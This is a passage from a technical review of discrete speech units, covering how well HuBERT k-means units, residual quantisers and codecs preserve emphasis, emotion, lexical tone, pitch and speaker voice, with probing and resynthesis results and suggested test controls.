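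Averaging the frames before clustering preserves much more information about prominence and emotion than averaging afterwards. Quantising the frames first and then averaging the centroids over each word gave an F1 of 0.121 for prominence, compared with 0.342 when averaging came first. For emotion, with averages over the whole utterance, accuracy was 28.3% when quantising came first and 50.7% when averaging did. This is probably because the phonetic differences between frames partly cancel in an average, so whatever the frames have in common makes up more of the vector. If clustering comes first, a small shift shared by all the frames may not move any of them to a different cluster, and averaging afterwards cannot recover the shift.

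This also helps explain why the method nearly matches continuous features for sad, angry and neutral speech but not for prominence. The emotion label is the same for the whole utterance, so a single sentence-level unit can encode it. Emphasis differs from word to word, and an average over one short word still contains a lot of information about its sounds.

The extra units add little to the bitrate. On the two corpora in the table, the method uses 509 to 518 bits a second, compared with 448 for 500 ordinary units and 548 for 2,000. These figures cover only the unit numbers. A decoder also needs the phone and word boundaries, which would take a few more bits per segment. The method also needs a transcript for the alignment, whereas one attraction of units is that they don't require text. Sanders and colleagues did not measure speaker information, but an average over a whole sentence is likely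 to preserve the voice along with the emotion.

They then trained a vocoder on Expresso, a corpus of speech in many expressive styles, using the units and a speaker label as input. A classifier checked whether the output had the right style, a speech recogniser transcribed it, and a program called UTMOS estimated how listeners would rate the quality of the speech on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Input to the vocoder | Style recognised (%) | Word error rate (%) | Estimated quality |
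|---|---|---|---|
| K = 500 | 24.5 | 20.7 | 2.23 |
| K = 2,000 | 31.6 | 18.6 | 2.37 |
| Segment-level codebooks | 41.2 | 17.5 | 2.51 |
| Continuous features | 74.7 | 13.4 | 3.08 |
| Original recordings | 88.4 | 12.9 | 3.46 |

This test produced the same ranking as the prominence scores. It used no human listeners, but its decoder processes the whole sequence and is much more powerful than a linear probe, so the large gap between units and continuous features is not due only to the probe's weakness.

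### Emotion and intonation in related tokens

Speech units lose the most emotional information when there is only one codebook. *Emotion-Aware Quantization for Discrete Speech Representations* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied residual vector quantisation to HuBERT Large, with up to 24 stages of 1,024 entries, and measured how well a classifier could still recognise emotion after each stage. Recognition was much worse with only the first three or four stages and improved with more. Ordinary k-means units correspond roughly to the first stage alone. In HuBERT, quantisation affected neutral speech most, perhaps because it has few distinctive acoustic features.

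They also fitted codebooks on speech with a single emotion. With few stages, a codebook fitted on angry speech preserved anger better than a balanced codebook did, but preserved other emotions worse. For a fixed number of units, the choice of training data seems mostly to move capacity from one kind of variation to another.

Intonation has received less direct study in k-means units, but there is related evidence from Mimi. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) used recordings of short English sentences that end in one of eight pitch patterns, which distinguish, for example, questions from statements and new information from old. Linear probes distinguished broad classes, such as rising and falling patterns, with 74% to 89% accuracy. Their accuracy was only 31% when choosing among all eight patterns, and 45% when Vigneaux and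 Cole grouped the patterns into the five classes that people reliably distinguish.

On every task, the codebook trained to imitate WavLM did worse than the first of the codebooks trained to reconstruct the audio. The probes were better at detecting how the pitch moved at the end of a sentence than whether the accented word had a high or low pitch. If the same holds for units from HuBERT, a system would recognise a question more easily than the woman's correction of "ten" to "nine".

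### Lexical tone

In a tone language, losing a word's pitch can turn it into a different word, whereas in English the word usually stays intact. Mandarin "ma" means "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold", depending on whether the pitch is high, rises, dips or falls. In Yorùbá, "ogun" can mean "war", "inheritance", "twenty" or "medicine". *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (Osakuade and King, 2024) gives an estimate that 60% to 70% of the world's languages use tone. For these languages, tone is part of the content that units should preserve.

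*ToneUnit* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported that Mandarin speech generated from units had the right syllables but often the wrong tones, an error it called "tone shift". A recogniser got 18.2% of characters wrong on speech generated from 1,000 k-means units from a Mandarin HuBERT, compared with 6.5% on the original recordings. In English, the word error rate rose from 1.8% to 5.0%. Errors nearly tripled in both languages, so these rates alone don't show that units suit Mandarin less well than English, but listeners' ratings suggest it. Ratings fell from 4.15 to 2.69 out of 5 in Mandarin and from 4.52 to 3.68 in English.

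Better evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who trained a speech encoder and quantiser to predict Mandarin phones marked with their tones. The resulting units gave a character error rate of 12.9%, compared with 25.8% for k-means units from the same type of encoder. Similar training on English phones, which have no tones, made much less difference (4.3% compared with 4.9%). In the new Mandarin units, the frequent units for the vowel [i] with a high tone were entirely different from those for [i] with a falling tone. One hour of labelled speech brought the error rate down to 15.0%, and ten hours did almost as well as 150. The training labels also identify the phones, so tone may not account for the whole improvement.

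Osakuade and King tested for tone directly. They took features from layer 9, fitted 200 clusters for each language, and trained probes to identify either the vowel or its tone. The table gives F1 scores for the sequence of continuous vectors, their average over the vowel, and the sequence of units. XLS-R is a multilingual model related to HuBERT.

| Language and model | Vowel, continuous | Vowel, averaged | Vowel, units | Tone, continuous | Tone, averaged | Tone, units |
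|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, HuBERT Base | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mandarin, Mandarin HuBERT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Yorùbá, HuBERT Base | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Yorùbá, XLS-R | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Tone scores fall sharply in every row, and a model trained on Mandarin helps only slightly. Another test compared all pairs of vowels by the edit distance between their strings of units. In Mandarin, different vowels were clearly farther apart than two examples of the same vowel, but different tones were not. But in Yorùbá, the units lost about as much vowel information as tone information, which doesn't fit the idea that clustering keeps phones and discards tone.

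Their later study, *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (Osakuade and King, 2026), removes much of that difficulty. It uses 500 clusters and HuBERT models trained on Mandarin and on African languages. After k-means quantization, the F1 for Mandarin phones (only vowels, as before) stays at 0.99, while the F1 for tone falls from 0.94 to 0.70. In Yorùbá, F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.95 for phones and from 0.92 to 0.77 for tone.

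The scores may be much better partly because the probes now receive each unit's centroid instead of its number. The two carry the same information, since each identifies the other. But two clusters that both contain [a] have similar centroids, so the probe doesn't have to learn separately what each unit stands for. The earlier study probably made units look worse than they were, for both vowels and tone. Tone still loses far more than phones do under the easier conditions.

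### Other quantisers and larger codebooks

K-means is only one way to form units, so Osakuade and King compared several methods, each with 500 codes in total. VQ, with one codebook, and RVQ, with two or four, are neural quantisers similar to a VQ-VAE. "Frame and phone codebooks" is a version of Sanders and colleagues' method. Residual k-means sorts averaged phones into 50 clusters, subtracts the centroid from each frame's vector, and sorts the residuals into 450 clusters.

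| Quantiser | Mandarin phone | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá phone | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (continuous features) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means, 500 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| VQ, 500 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| RVQ, 2 × 250 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| RVQ, 4 × 125 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| K-means on averaged phones, 500 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Frame and phone codebooks, 2 × 250 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
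| Residual k-means, 50 + 450 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

None of the quantisation methods captures tone nearly as well as the continuous features. The neural quantisers do better than k-means in Mandarin but slightly worse in Yorùbá, where residual k-means is best. Residual k-means captures tone better than k-means in both languages, but it needs phone boundaries to form the units.

K-means with 500 units and RVQ with four codebooks of 125 have the same number of codes, but k-means uses 9 bits per frame and RVQ uses about 28 (4 × log₂ 125). A single k-means codebook of 5,000 units uses only 12.3 bits and has a Mandarin tone score of 0.87, which is higher than any score in the table for quantised features. Osakuade and King therefore have weak support for suggesting that RVQ captures tone that even a very large single codebook cannot.

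Their practical objection to large codebooks is stronger. The Mandarin tone score rises from 0.70 with 500 units to 0.80 with 1,000, but increasing the number to 5,000 adds only 0.07. Even with 10,000 units, the score appears to level off below that of continuous features. A language model would have to learn to use thousands of additional units, many of which may differ in ways unrelated to tone.

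### Why clustering favours vowels over tones

Osakuade and King think that tone accounts for much less of the variation in HuBERT's features than phones do. To see how this affects k-means, suppose two vowels are 10 apart along one direction and two tones are 2 apart along another, with all four combinations equally common. With two clusters, separating the vowels leaves each vector at a distance of 1 from its centroid, for a squared error of 1. Separating the tones leaves a distance of 5 and a squared error of 25, so k-means separates the vowels.

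Two more clusters would be enough to separate the tones if nothing else varied. But if each vowel also has two versions 4 apart, depending on the consonant before it, k-means uses the additional clusters to separate those versions first, and it separates the tones only when there are eight clusters. Real features vary in many more ways, which could explain why larger codebooks help so slowly. This explanation also fits the results of residual k-means, where subtracting the phone centroids removes much of the larger variation before the second clustering.

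Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Prosodic ABX* that prosodic differences are prominent in the distances between continuous features, which seems to conflict with this account. They adapted the ABX test so that A and B have the same phones and differ only in tone, pitch accent or stress. X has the same prosody as A but comes from another speaker. They compared the best layer of each of 17 models with native listeners. For Mandarin tone, the best model had an error rate of 5% and listeners had 2%. For Japanese pitch accent, the rates were 19% and 9%.

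The two findings are compatible because A, B and X all contain the same phones, so in the ABX test tone only has to be clearer than the differences between speakers and recordings. K-means has to divide all the sounds of a language with one codebook, so tone also has to stand out against the differences between phones. A good score on prosodic ABX therefore shows that a layer contains tone in a usable form, but doesn't guarantee that the layer's units will encode it.

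Sun and colleagues also found that the Japanese error was a median of 9.4 percentage points lower when the models processed the whole sentence instead of a word cut out of it. Like Onda and colleagues' result for emphasis, this suggests that the features encode pitch partly by comparison with the surrounding speech. Someone testing units for tone should extract them from complete sentences.

### Why averaging erases a pitch contour

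Averaging over a phone before clustering lowers the tone score in Mandarin from 0.70 to 0.57, but in Yorùbá only from 0.77 to 0.76. Mandarin tones are mostly movements of pitch, and a vowel that rises steadily from 180 to 240 hertz has the same average, 210, as one that falls from 240 to 180 or stays level at 210. Yorùbá mainly uses level tones, so a high-tone vowel still has a higher average pitch than a low-tone one.

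However, each HuBERT vector can reflect the frames around it, so even a single vector may indicate rising pitch. In the 2024 study, averaging the continuous features of Mandarin HuBERT without clustering lowered the tone score only from 0.79 to 0.76, so the average still contained most of the accessible tone information. Much of the loss probably occurs when k-means then replaces that average with one of 500 units. The vowel then has one unit instead of a sequence of several, which leaves less room for information other than the vowel's identity.

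This doesn't contradict the benefit Sanders and colleagues found from averaging before clustering. They compared it with averaging after clustering, and their system also kept a separate unit for every frame.

The difference between the two languages may have other causes. The Mandarin recordings come from 400 speakers and the Yorùbá recordings from one, whose high tones always lie in roughly the same range. With many speakers, one person's low tone may have the same F0 as another's high tone, so the Yorùbá results might be worse on a corpus with more speakers. The Mandarin labels also give the dictionary tone of each word, although speakers change some tones in context. The first syllable of "nǐ hǎo" ("hello") has a dipping tone in the dictionary and a rising one in speech, so a unit that correctly encodes the rise would count as an error.

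Osakuade and King expect other kinds of prosody to degrade in the same way as tone. That is plausible for intonation, which also depends mainly on pitch. English stress may be better preserved, because it often changes the vowel itself. In Sun and colleagues' test, both listeners and models did best on pairs such as the noun and verb "conduct", whose first vowel is unstressed and weaker in the verb. Units that distinguish the full vowel from the weak one will preserve that contrast even if they lose the pitch. To preserve pitch, developers often supply F0 as a separate input or retrain the units to retain it, as *Phonological Tokenizer* (Onda, Futami and colleagues, 2026) does.

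## Turning the units back into speech

The separate F0 input in Polyak and colleagues' three-input design also lets researchers change one input and measure which properties of the output change with it. This test is a form of resynthesis, in which researchers compare speech generated from a recording's units with the original. Polyak and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2021. Their vocoder is still common, and *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last stage of a standard spoken language model.

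### A vocoder with three inputs

The content input is a string of HuBERT units (layer 6, K = 100). For the pitch input, a tracker measures F0 200 times a second, and a small VQ-VAE compresses the track to 12.5 codes a second, each chosen from 20. For the voice, a network trained on speaker verification reduces a recording to a single vector of 256 numbers. The vocoder G combines them:

$$\hat{x} = G(z_{\text{content}},\, z_{F0},\, z_{\text{speaker}})$$

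G is a modified version of HiFi-GAN, a widely used vocoder. It looks up a trainable vector for each unit and each F0 code, stretches the two sequences to the same length, and attaches the speaker vector to every frame. A series of layers then expands the frames into a waveform. The three encoders stay frozen while the vocoder is trained.

The vocoder's training has two main parts. The first penalises differences between the spectrograms of the output and the original, which favours output that matches that particular recording. The second is adversarial, in that other networks learn to distinguish real speech from generated speech while the vocoder learns to produce speech they classify as real. This favours any output that sounds real, even if it differs from the recording.

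Training doesn't force the vocoder to take each property from its intended input. If the units encode the speaker's voice, the vocoder can use them, as well as the intended speaker input, to reproduce that voice.

### Changing the voice or the pitch

If the vocoder receives the Glaswegian woman's units and F0 code with another speaker's vector, and the output still sounds partly like her, then the units or the F0 code carry information about her voice. Polyak and colleagues converted each test recording to five random target voices and used a verifier to compare the results with real recordings of the targets. A low equal error rate (EER) means the conversion worked.

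For pitch, they replaced the F0 of all voiced frames with the speaker's mean and compared the output with the original recording. The error is high if the output followed the flat input and low if it kept the original pitch pattern, which must then have come through the units because the F0 input no longer contained it.

They compared HuBERT with CPC and with a VQ-VAE that learns its code by reconstructing waveforms. The table gives the results on VCTK in per cent. The voicing error is the share of frames that are voiced in one recording and unvoiced in the other.

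| Units | Word error rate, same voice | Word error rate, new voice | EER, same voice | EER, new voice | Voicing error, original F0 | Voicing error, flattened F0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 11.4 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| CPC | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 25.3 |
| VQ-VAE | 19.8 | 29.4 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

The original recordings had a word error rate of 4.3% and an equal error rate of 3.3%. HuBERT units preserve the words best, although their word error rate is still well over twice that of the originals. The VQ-VAE code has the most word errors, even though it uses 800 bits a second compared with 350 for HuBERT, but it has the fewest voicing errors.

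Changing the voice degrades the VQ-VAE's output the most, raising its EER by 7.3 points and its word error rate by 9.6. This is probably because its code still contains the source speaker's voice, which conflicts with the new speaker vector. CPC has a lower EER than HuBERT both before and after conversion, but conversion raises the EER by 0.6 points for CPC and 0.2 for HuBERT. CPC's lower EER after conversion is therefore not evidence that its units contain less of the source speaker's voice.

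The flattening result needs more care, because voicing error doesn't measure how high the pitch is. Polyak and colleagues also report an F0 frame error, which counts a frame as wrong if its voicing is wrong or its pitch is off by more than 20% (about three semitones). Subtracting the voicing error from this gives the share of frames in which only the pitch is wrong. On VCTK, flattening raises that share from 0.7% to 3.2% for HuBERT and from 0.4% to 0.8% for the VQ-VAE. On LJSpeech, a corpus of one woman reading aloud, it rises from 1.9% to 9.2% for HuBERT and from 1.4% to 1.5% for the VQ-VAE. The pitch results agree with the voicing results, but most of the F0 frame error comes from voicing.

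Flattening the F0 track should change only the pitch of voiced frames, so its effect on voicing is odd. The F0 encoder learned from natural speech and may represent a flat track poorly. But HuBERT units largely distinguish voiced sounds from unvoiced ones, so the vocoder could have taken the voicing from them. The jump in errors suggests that it relied on the F0 code instead. A vocoder can thus ignore information in the units when another input supplies it more directly, and the same may apply to speaker identity. The low EER after conversion shows that a new speaker vector can override any speaker information in the units. The units may still contain such information, since probes can identify many speakers from units like these.

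### A codec at 365 bits a second

The same system can compress speech. With K = 50, each unit takes 6 bits, so 50 units a second take 300 bits. The F0 code adds 65, making 365 bits a second. Polyak and colleagues asked listeners to rate 20 sentences from 1 to 100, with the original recording as a reference. The sentences came from five speakers outside the training data. The system scored higher than the conventional codecs Opus (9,000 bits a second) and Codec2 (2,400) and the neural codec LPCNet (1,600).

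The total doesn't include the speaker vector. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the vector takes 8,192 bits, as much as 22 seconds of speech at this rate. The sender transmits it only once, so it adds little to a long call from one speaker.

### Speech from stored snippets

A neural vocoder has millions of parameters and learns a great deal about speech, so it is hard to tell how much of its output comes from the units. Sicherman and Adi therefore built a "lookup vocoder" with no neural network. It stores the first snippet of audio for each unit in a set of recordings, then joins the stored snippets to turn a new string of units into sound. A speech recogniser transcribes the result, which gives a character error rate (CER).

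They tried four ways of choosing a snippet. For unit 40 in the deduplicated string 8 40 17 8, where it lasts three frames, the vocoder can look for any snippet of unit 40, one that lasts three frames, one that comes between units 8 and 17, or one that meets both conditions. The table gives the CER for each in per cent.

| Basis for choosing the snippet | HuBERT, K = 50 | HuBERT, K = 100 | HuBERT, K = 200 | MFCC, K = 200 |
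|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit alone | 58.4 | 57.5 | 19.9 | 61.3 |
| Unit and duration | 47.2 | 26.6 | 15.6 | 61.5 |
| Unit and its neighbours | 15.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 30.5 |
| Unit, neighbours and duration | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Neural vocoder | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 41.7 |

With 200 HuBERT units, using one fixed sound per unit lets the recogniser get about 80% of the characters right. Matching the neighbouring units as well cuts the errors by three quarters, to near the neural vocoder's level. Matching duration adds little once the neighbours match, but with 100 units it helps a lot when the neighbours aren't matched.

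Context probably matters so much for two reasons. A unit may cover several similar sounds, and its neighbours help to determine which one the speaker produced. Speech sounds also run into one another. The start of a vowel is different after [n] than after [t], so a snippet from the wrong context produces an abrupt join that may cause recognition errors. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a system that turns units into sound has to process them as a sequence. Giving each unit a fixed sound makes the units seem much less informative than they are.

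The MFCC column shows that the lookup test can also make units look better than they are. MFCC clusters are poor at identifying speech sounds, and their CER with the neural vocoder is 41.7%, yet the most specific kind of lookup lowers it to 6.2%. Part of the reason is that the lookup vocoder pastes in the original audio whenever it has no matching snippet. With neighbours and duration, this happened for 12.6% of the MFCC lookups and 4.9% of the HuBERT ones. With neighbours alone, it happened for 2.5% and 1.5%, so comparing the CERs from that lookup, 30.5% for MFCC and 4.7% for HuBERT, is much fairer.

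### When the vocoder or the recogniser guesses

Yeh and Tang object to using resynthesis to measure what units contain. An adversarial vocoder learns to produce speech that sounds real, so it may invent plausible details that the units leave out. The speech recogniser that scores the output can also guess, which makes the result even harder to interpret. They instead measure the information in the units directly, without generating speech.

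Yi and Kim (2026) documented both problems in *From Hallucination to Articulation*. They modified Polyak and colleagues' design to use only 187.5 bits a second, with 25 content codes a second from a codebook of 32. The output sometimes contained the wrong speech sounds, clearly pronounced. The measured error rate also depended heavily on the recogniser. On the same output, Whisper got 3.0% of the words wrong and wav2vec 2.0 got 8.8% wrong, compared with 1.0% and 1.7% on the original recordings. Whisper may be better at recognising unclear speech or at predicting words from context.

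Speech recognisers can output words that nobody spoke. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examines transcripts that Whisper generates from recordings with no speech in them. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe fluent transcripts unrelated to the speech in the recording.

Such guessing can affect which system looks best. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers*, Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026) played single words to about 100 listeners, who chose between two options that differ in one sound, such as "back" and "bag". An anonymiser that converts speech to text and back had a lower word error rate on LibriSpeech sentences (4.3%) than one built on a neural codec (5.9%). But listeners chose the right word about 85% of the time with the first and 93% with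 the second, compared with 96% for clean recordings. In a full sentence, a recogniser can often work out from the other words that someone carried a "bag". The two tests used different material, so guessing may not explain the whole reversal.

A high quality score does not show that resynthesised speech is faithful to the original recording. In *Phonological Tokenizer*, Onda and colleagues observed that tokens focused on linguistic content produce neutral-sounding speech whatever the style of the input, and that automatic measures tend to favour neutral speech. An angry recording that comes out calm and clear may therefore receive an excellent score.

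The objection has a good answer, at least for content. A vocoder can generate a clean consonant, but it can't supply the identity of the consonant the speaker produced. If the output has the right one far more often than anyone could guess from the surrounding words, the information must have come through the inputs. Comparisons are also safer than absolute scores. Yi and Kim's two recognisers gave different error rates but ranked four versions of the codec in the same order, and listeners' ratings of how well the speech matched the text broadly agreed with that ranking.

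Resynthesis is also a useful test for developers of spoken dialogue systems. These systems need a vocoder, so information that no vocoder can recover is of little use. The test is less suited to assessing privacy, because an attacker can train a classifier on the units without generating any audio.

### Resynthesis without a speaker input

The speaker vector makes it hard to tell how much of the voice comes from the units. In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) removed the vector and trained a generator on LibriTTS, a corpus of audiobooks, with the speech representation as its only input.

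Many different recordings could produce the same string of units. If all of them have the same words, the generated speech will have those words too. If they come from many different speakers, the generated voice usually won't match the original speaker's. Any resemblance to the original speaker beyond chance must therefore come from information in the units.

A verifier compared the output with real recordings of the source speaker, so a higher EER here means less of the speaker's voice remained. Torres and colleagues also measured how often the recogniser's transcript changed, how well a classifier could predict the source speaker's sex (always guessing "female" is right 52.9% of the time), and how closely the output's F0 followed the original's.

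| Input to the generator | Word changes (%) | EER (%) | Sex predicted correctly (%) | F0 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT layer 6, continuous | 0.5 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 0.94 |
| K-means, K = 1,024 | 1.7 | 32.4 | 91.7 | 0.48 |
| K-means, K = 256 | 2.3 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 0.41 |
| K-means, K = 64 | 5.8 | 36.0 | 84.0 | 0.40 |
| VQ-VAE on HuBERT features, K = 1,024 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 99.3 | 0.88 |
| Phone labels | 2.9 | 43.0 | 68.6 | 0.26 |

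K-means units keep the words almost intact and lose much, but not all, of the voice. With 1,024 units, the output voice matched the original speaker's sex in nine cases out of ten. The units also carry the speaker's typical pitch. With 256 units, the average pitch of the output was typically within about two semitones of the original, compared with half a semitone for continuous features and four and a half for phone labels.

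The phone labels are a useful baseline because they contain no direct information about pitch or voice. Their F0 correlation is still 0.26, since the words and their timing partly determine where the pitch rises and falls. An accurate transcript with timings would therefore account for much of the 0.41 correlation for 256 units. The labels' EER of 43% is probably also due to indirect cues, such as differences in text, pronunciation and speaking rate.

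Torres and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a better generator might recover more from the units. They tested this by tripling the generator's size, to 221 million parameters. With 256 k-means units, the EER fell only from 36.1% to 34.8%, and the F0 correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.43. Accuracy in predicting sex rose from 78.4% to 85.0%, but the change was not statistically significant. This suggests that the dip at K = 256 in the table is mostly noise.

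Training a speaker verifier directly on the units can also extract more speaker information, as a larger generator does. Duret and colleagues' verifier, trained this way, had an EER of about 20% for layer 6 with 1,024 units, compared with 32.4% here. The corpora differ, but a network trained to recognise speakers would plausibly find more speaker information than one trained to generate speech.

Their results also clearly suggest that the generator invents part of the sound. Many generators have a guidance setting that makes the output follow the input more strongly. At the higher of two settings, speech generated from 256 k-means units had an estimated quality of 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for real recordings passed only through the final vocoder. The units leave out the original's noise and room acoustics, and the generator replaces them with cleaner sound.

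### Controls for a resynthesis test

Someone running their own test can rule out most of these problems by adding a few conditions:

- Test on speakers who are absent from the vocoder's training data. Otherwise it may have learned which units go with which voice.
- Train one vocoder without the speaker input, and another without the F0 input if pitch is the question.
- Keep the speaker vector and the F0 code, but shuffle the units or take them from another recording. Any resemblance to the original that remains comes from the other inputs or from the scoring software.
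- Train a vocoder on phone labels with their timings, as a baseline for pitch and voice.
- Score the words with two different recognisers, and repeat the test with a larger vocoder.
- Ask people which word they heard, preferably from pairs such as "back" and "bag".

Listeners' quality ratings alone can miss changes in intonation. In *Kanade*, Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) resynthesised speech from WavLM features, either as continuous vectors or as k-means units at 25 a second. Listeners rated the continuous version 72.1 out of 100 and the unit version 72.4, and the word error rates were 2.0% and 2.7% respectively. But the F0 correlation with the original was 0.94 for the continuous features and 0.67 for the units, so the unit-based speech followed the original pitch less closely.

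### Does the emphasis survive?

For "nine", whether the right word stands out matters more than a correlation over the whole sentence. *EmphAssess* (de Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark for this. Its 3,652 synthetic recordings, in four voices, each have at least one emphasised word. Every sentence occurs in at least two versions with the emphasis in different places, so a system can't do well by always stressing the same word.

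The benchmark measures emphasis with an F1 score. Whisper first transcribes the output and timestamps each word. A classifier then labels every 20-millisecond frame as emphasised or not, and a word counts as emphasised if more than half of its frames are. Finally, a program matches the output words to the input words, so the benchmark can also score paraphrases and translations.

| System | F1 for emphasis (%) |
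|---|---|
| Original recordings | 89 |
| HuBERT units with added prosody | 88 |
| HuBERT units, K = 100 | 42 |
| SeamlessM4T | 18 |

Units alone preserve some of the emphasis. De Seyssel and colleagues put chance at zero, reasoning that a model with no information about emphasis should not produce any. However, SeamlessM4T, a translation model they did not expect to encode prosody, scored 18%, which suggests a more cautious baseline. HuBERT units scored 42%, well above that baseline but less than half the score of the original speech.

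The system with added prosody receives F0 and duration as well as units, and it loses almost nothing. The comparison doesn't show how much F0 and duration each contribute. The recordings are also easier than real speech because the synthetic voices mark emphasis very consistently. The classifier's F1 was 93% on the synthetic voices and 78% on human speech. Human annotators were more conservative. When they marked a word as emphasised, they were right 86% of the time, but they found only half of the intended emphases.

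### Does the speaking style survive?

For *EXPRESSO* (2023), Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues recorded 47 hours of read and improvised speech by four actors in 26 styles, such as whispering, laughing and sounding confused. They resynthesised it from HuBERT units with a vocoder that also received a speaker label but, unlike Polyak and colleagues' vocoder, no F0 code. A classifier trained on the original recordings then identified the style of the output. *Spirit LM* (2024) adds pitch and style tokens to its units and reports results on the same benchmark.

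| Resynthesised from | Style recognised, read (%) | Style recognised, improvised (%) | Pitch wrong by over 20%, read (% of frames) | Word error rate, read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 92.5 | 75.7 | – | 14.8 |
| HuBERT, K = 500 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 31 | 24.2 |
| HuBERT, K = 2,000 | 39.2 | 24.0 | 31 | 21.6 |
| HuBERT, K = 2,000, with style label | 78.3 | 62.2 | 26 | 22.4 |
| *Spirit LM*, with pitch and style tokens | 56.0 | 47.7 | 16 | 22.4 |
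| EnCodec, one codebook | 57.8 | 44.4 | 8 | 34.4 |
| EnCodec, eight codebooks | 78.7 | 64.5 | 4 | 16.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare the style scores with a chance level of 3.8%, or one in 26. That is too low for read speech, because the main read material covers only seven styles, and a vocoder that made everything sound neutral would be right about one time in seven. HuBERT units still score higher than one in seven, but they lose most of the style. Going from 500 to 2,000 units improves style somewhat but doesn't improve pitch.

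In the row with the style label, the vocoder also receives the correct style as input. The large improvement shows that the vocoder can produce the styles when given the label, so its limitations don't explain the low scores with units alone. But the style information in that row comes from the label, so the result is little evidence of what the units encode.

How much style survives also depends on the vocoder's training data. With 500 units, changing the output voice to another of the four actors lowered style recognition on read speech only from 33.2% to 29.8%. With the LJSpeech voice, which the vocoder was trained on only in neutral reading, it fell to 8.5%. The units were the same in both cases, so a low style score may mean that the vocoder never learned how the target speaker sounds when whispering or laughing.

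EnCodec's single codebook uses about as many bits as the HuBERT units and preserves pitch and style far better, but a third of the words come out wrong. The tokens in *Spirit LM* avoid much of this trade-off. They use only 307 bits a second and have half the pitch error of the HuBERT units, with a similar word error rate.

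## What the model removes and what the quantiser removes

Speech rebuilt from HuBERT units follows the original pitch poorly, but this doesn't show whether HuBERT's layers or the k-means clustering discarded the pitch information. A different quantiser could keep that information only if HuBERT's features still contain it.

A researcher can distinguish these cases by training the same kind of probe on three inputs. Each feature vector is the sum of its centroid and its residual:

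$$h_t = c_{z_t} + e_t$$

If the probe does badly on the features h, either the model has lost the property or that layer represents it in a form the probe can't use. If the probe does well on h but badly on the centroids c, the quantiser caused the loss. A probe on the residual e shows what information is in the part that k-means discards.

The residual score is easy to misread. For a property Y, such as the phone,

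$$I(Y;h) = I(Y;z) + I(Y;e\mid z)$$

because the unit z and the residual together determine the feature vector, and the reverse. The last term is what the residual adds for someone who already knows the unit, so it is exactly what quantisation loses about Y. A probe on the residual alone measures something else, I(Y; e). That can be large even when the units have lost nothing, because both parts can contain the same information.

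### Which layers are best for what

*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed every layer of 11 models. It averaged each layer's vectors over a recording and trained a small network to predict the speaker's identity and sex, the emotion, and whether pitch, tempo and loudness were high, normal or low. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) trained its own HuBERT Base and mostly probed single frames. The table combines both papers' results for HuBERT Base with those of *Where Does Timbre Hide?* Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional layers.

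| Property | Best layer | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch level of a recording | 0 | Chiu and colleagues |
| F0 of a frame, in hertz | 1 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Speaker's sex | 3 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Speaker | 4 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Speaker | 5 | *Where Does Timbre Hide?* |
| Emotion | 6 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's own range | 7 | Tanibata and colleagues |
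| Position of stress in a word | 7 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Phone | 9 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Tempo | 11 | Chiu and colleagues |

Speaker information is easiest to detect in the early layers and phones in later ones. The exact layers are less certain because Chiu and colleagues identified each peak using only 200 test recordings. With that many recordings, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the ranking of neighbouring layers could easily change.

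A peak also doesn't show how much information the other layers have lost. For F0 in hertz, the probe explains 0.89 of the variance in layer 1 but only about 0.69 in layer 8, which makes the typical error about 1.7 times as large. But a probe that only classifies frames as high or low for the speaker performs about equally well in every layer, with F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.86. The middle layers seem to keep the rise and fall of pitch but lose some information about its overall level. This fits Onda and colleagues' finding that units change more when the pitch of one word is raised than when the pitch of a whole sentence is.

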